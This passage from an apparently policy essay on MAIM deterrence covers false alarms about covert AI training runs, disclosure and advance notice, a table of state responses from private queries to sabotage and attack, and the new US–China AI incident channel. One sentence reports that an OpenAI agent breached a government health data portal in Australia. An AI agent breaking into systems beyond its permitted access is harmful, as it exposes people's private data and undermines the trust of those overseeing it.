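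Gradual escalation also takes time. If a government allowed ten days for a private question, ten for a formal warning and ten more for mild sabotage to take effect, a sizeable training run could finish within those 30 days. The government would have more time for these steps during the months of preparation before a run, but evidence of a site's purpose tends to be weakest then.

### Whether fear of a mistake encourages disclosure

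Perhaps the best argument for MAIM is that governments will not accept intrusive verification without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one. An innocent government could protect its data centers by showing what they are used for. As more governments did so, secrecy would look more suspicious, and the remaining innocent ones would have a stronger reason to disclose too.

Disclosure works less well when innocent governments have other secrets. A state that uses the same data center for intelligence work may prefer some risk of sabotage to letting a rival inspect it. Disclosure also tells the rival where the chips are and how they get their power, which a saboteur would want to know. Fear of sabotage, which leads some governments to disclose, might therefore lead others to secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of fortifying AI projects,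 threatening massive retaliation, and making their progress hard for outsiders to judge. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings.

The nuclear cases are discouraging. North Korea opened Kumchang-ri only after months of bargaining. By 2003 Iraq was letting inspectors into every site they asked to see, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government that remembers Iraq may doubt that disclosure would protect it. Governments would have a stronger incentive to disclose if rivals promised in advance not to attack declared sites that passed inspection, and had a record of keeping such promises.

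In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes relying less on threats and more on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whereas under MAIM states would leave their projects vulnerable. Resilience could make false alarms less dangerous. If a country expected to survive a rival's temporary lead, missing a covert run would harm it less, so it would need a higher probability that one was under way before attacking. A suspicious rival might still mistake the new defences for preparations to seek dominance.

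### Responses compared by the harm of a mistake

Since an unsettled alarm may well be false, a government should consider what it could undo afterwards.

| Response | Can the government undo it? | Harm if the alarm is false | Weakness if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Almost entirely | A little offence and some staff time | Warns the operator |
| Public accusation | Partly, since a retraction may not restore trust | Damaged relations, and less room for either side to back down | May harden the operator's refusal |
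| Trade restriction | On paper, but customers may have found other suppliers | Losses for innocent companies, and fewer sales records to monitor | Does little about chips already installed |
| Sabotage | Sometimes, if engineers have clean copies of the weights | Lost work, failures in civilian services, possible retaliation | May only delay the project |
| Military attack | No | Deaths and possibly war | Copies of the model may survive elsewhere |

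The order of responses is not fixed. A narrow trade measure, such as holding one company's chip delivery for 30 days, could do less harm than a president's televised accusation. The delay would also give investigators time to ask questions.

Broad trade restrictions are easier to announce than to reverse. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Although this was not a response to an alarm about a covert run, it shows how such a measure could affect monitoring. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saw few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy under licence, as China tries to develop its own. If Chinese developers switch to domestic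 chips, monitors will learn less about them from foreign sales records and cloud companies, and lifting the restrictions later might not bring those customers back.

Sabotage is more reversible than bombing, though less so than it first appears. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can often recover from a crash. But they may not notice corrupted training data, and could later release a damaged model to hospitals or banks. If the alarm was false, the attacker would then have to choose between confessing and letting the harm continue.

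### Advance notice

Advance notice can prevent some false alarms. A government could tell its rival where a large training run will take place, when it will start and roughly how much computing power it will use. In Arnold's example, China could announce the national cloud service, its sites and its main customers before the chips arrived.

In the earlier example of a satellite classifier, 1,000 sites produced about 20 false alarms and one site hosted a covert run. If investigators could confirm notices from operators that explained 15 of those false alarms, the chance that any remaining flagged site hosted the covert run would rise from 4.5% to about 16%. An operator could give notice of a lawful project as cover for a secret one, but investigators could at least check the claims in the notice.

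The notice also has to reach the people watching. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. An AI notice sent to a trade ministry would fail in the same way if the analysts studying satellite images never saw it.

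### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China began building an AI crisis channel in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their first AI dialogue took place within existing trade talks. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, and China confirmed both points the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI". An American message about a "super intelligence incident" might therefore not involve superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the word, which could cause confusion in a crisis.

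The channel seems intended mainly for accidents and attacks involving AI systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to send an alert. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, so such incidents do cross borders. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

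Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That is different from asking about a suspected covert run, which a government hiding it would have no reason to report. The channel for these warnings could still help if the two governments agreed that either could use it to ask about a particular site and expect an answer within, say, 48 hours. Neither of the September statements provides for such questions.

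Progress since then has been modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected the next dialogue to cover a direct channel for alerts and ways to share testing methods. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November.

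Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if both governments honour it, the agreement would not reveal how anyone trains AI, because it concerns how armed forces use it.

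Politics can easily interrupt a new channel, as it has interrupted older military ones. American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 under an agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

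The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable to suspension because it is part of the trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who chaired its first session, also negotiate over tariffs, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A dispute over chip exports could suspend the dialogue just as one government became suspicious of the other's large chip purchases.
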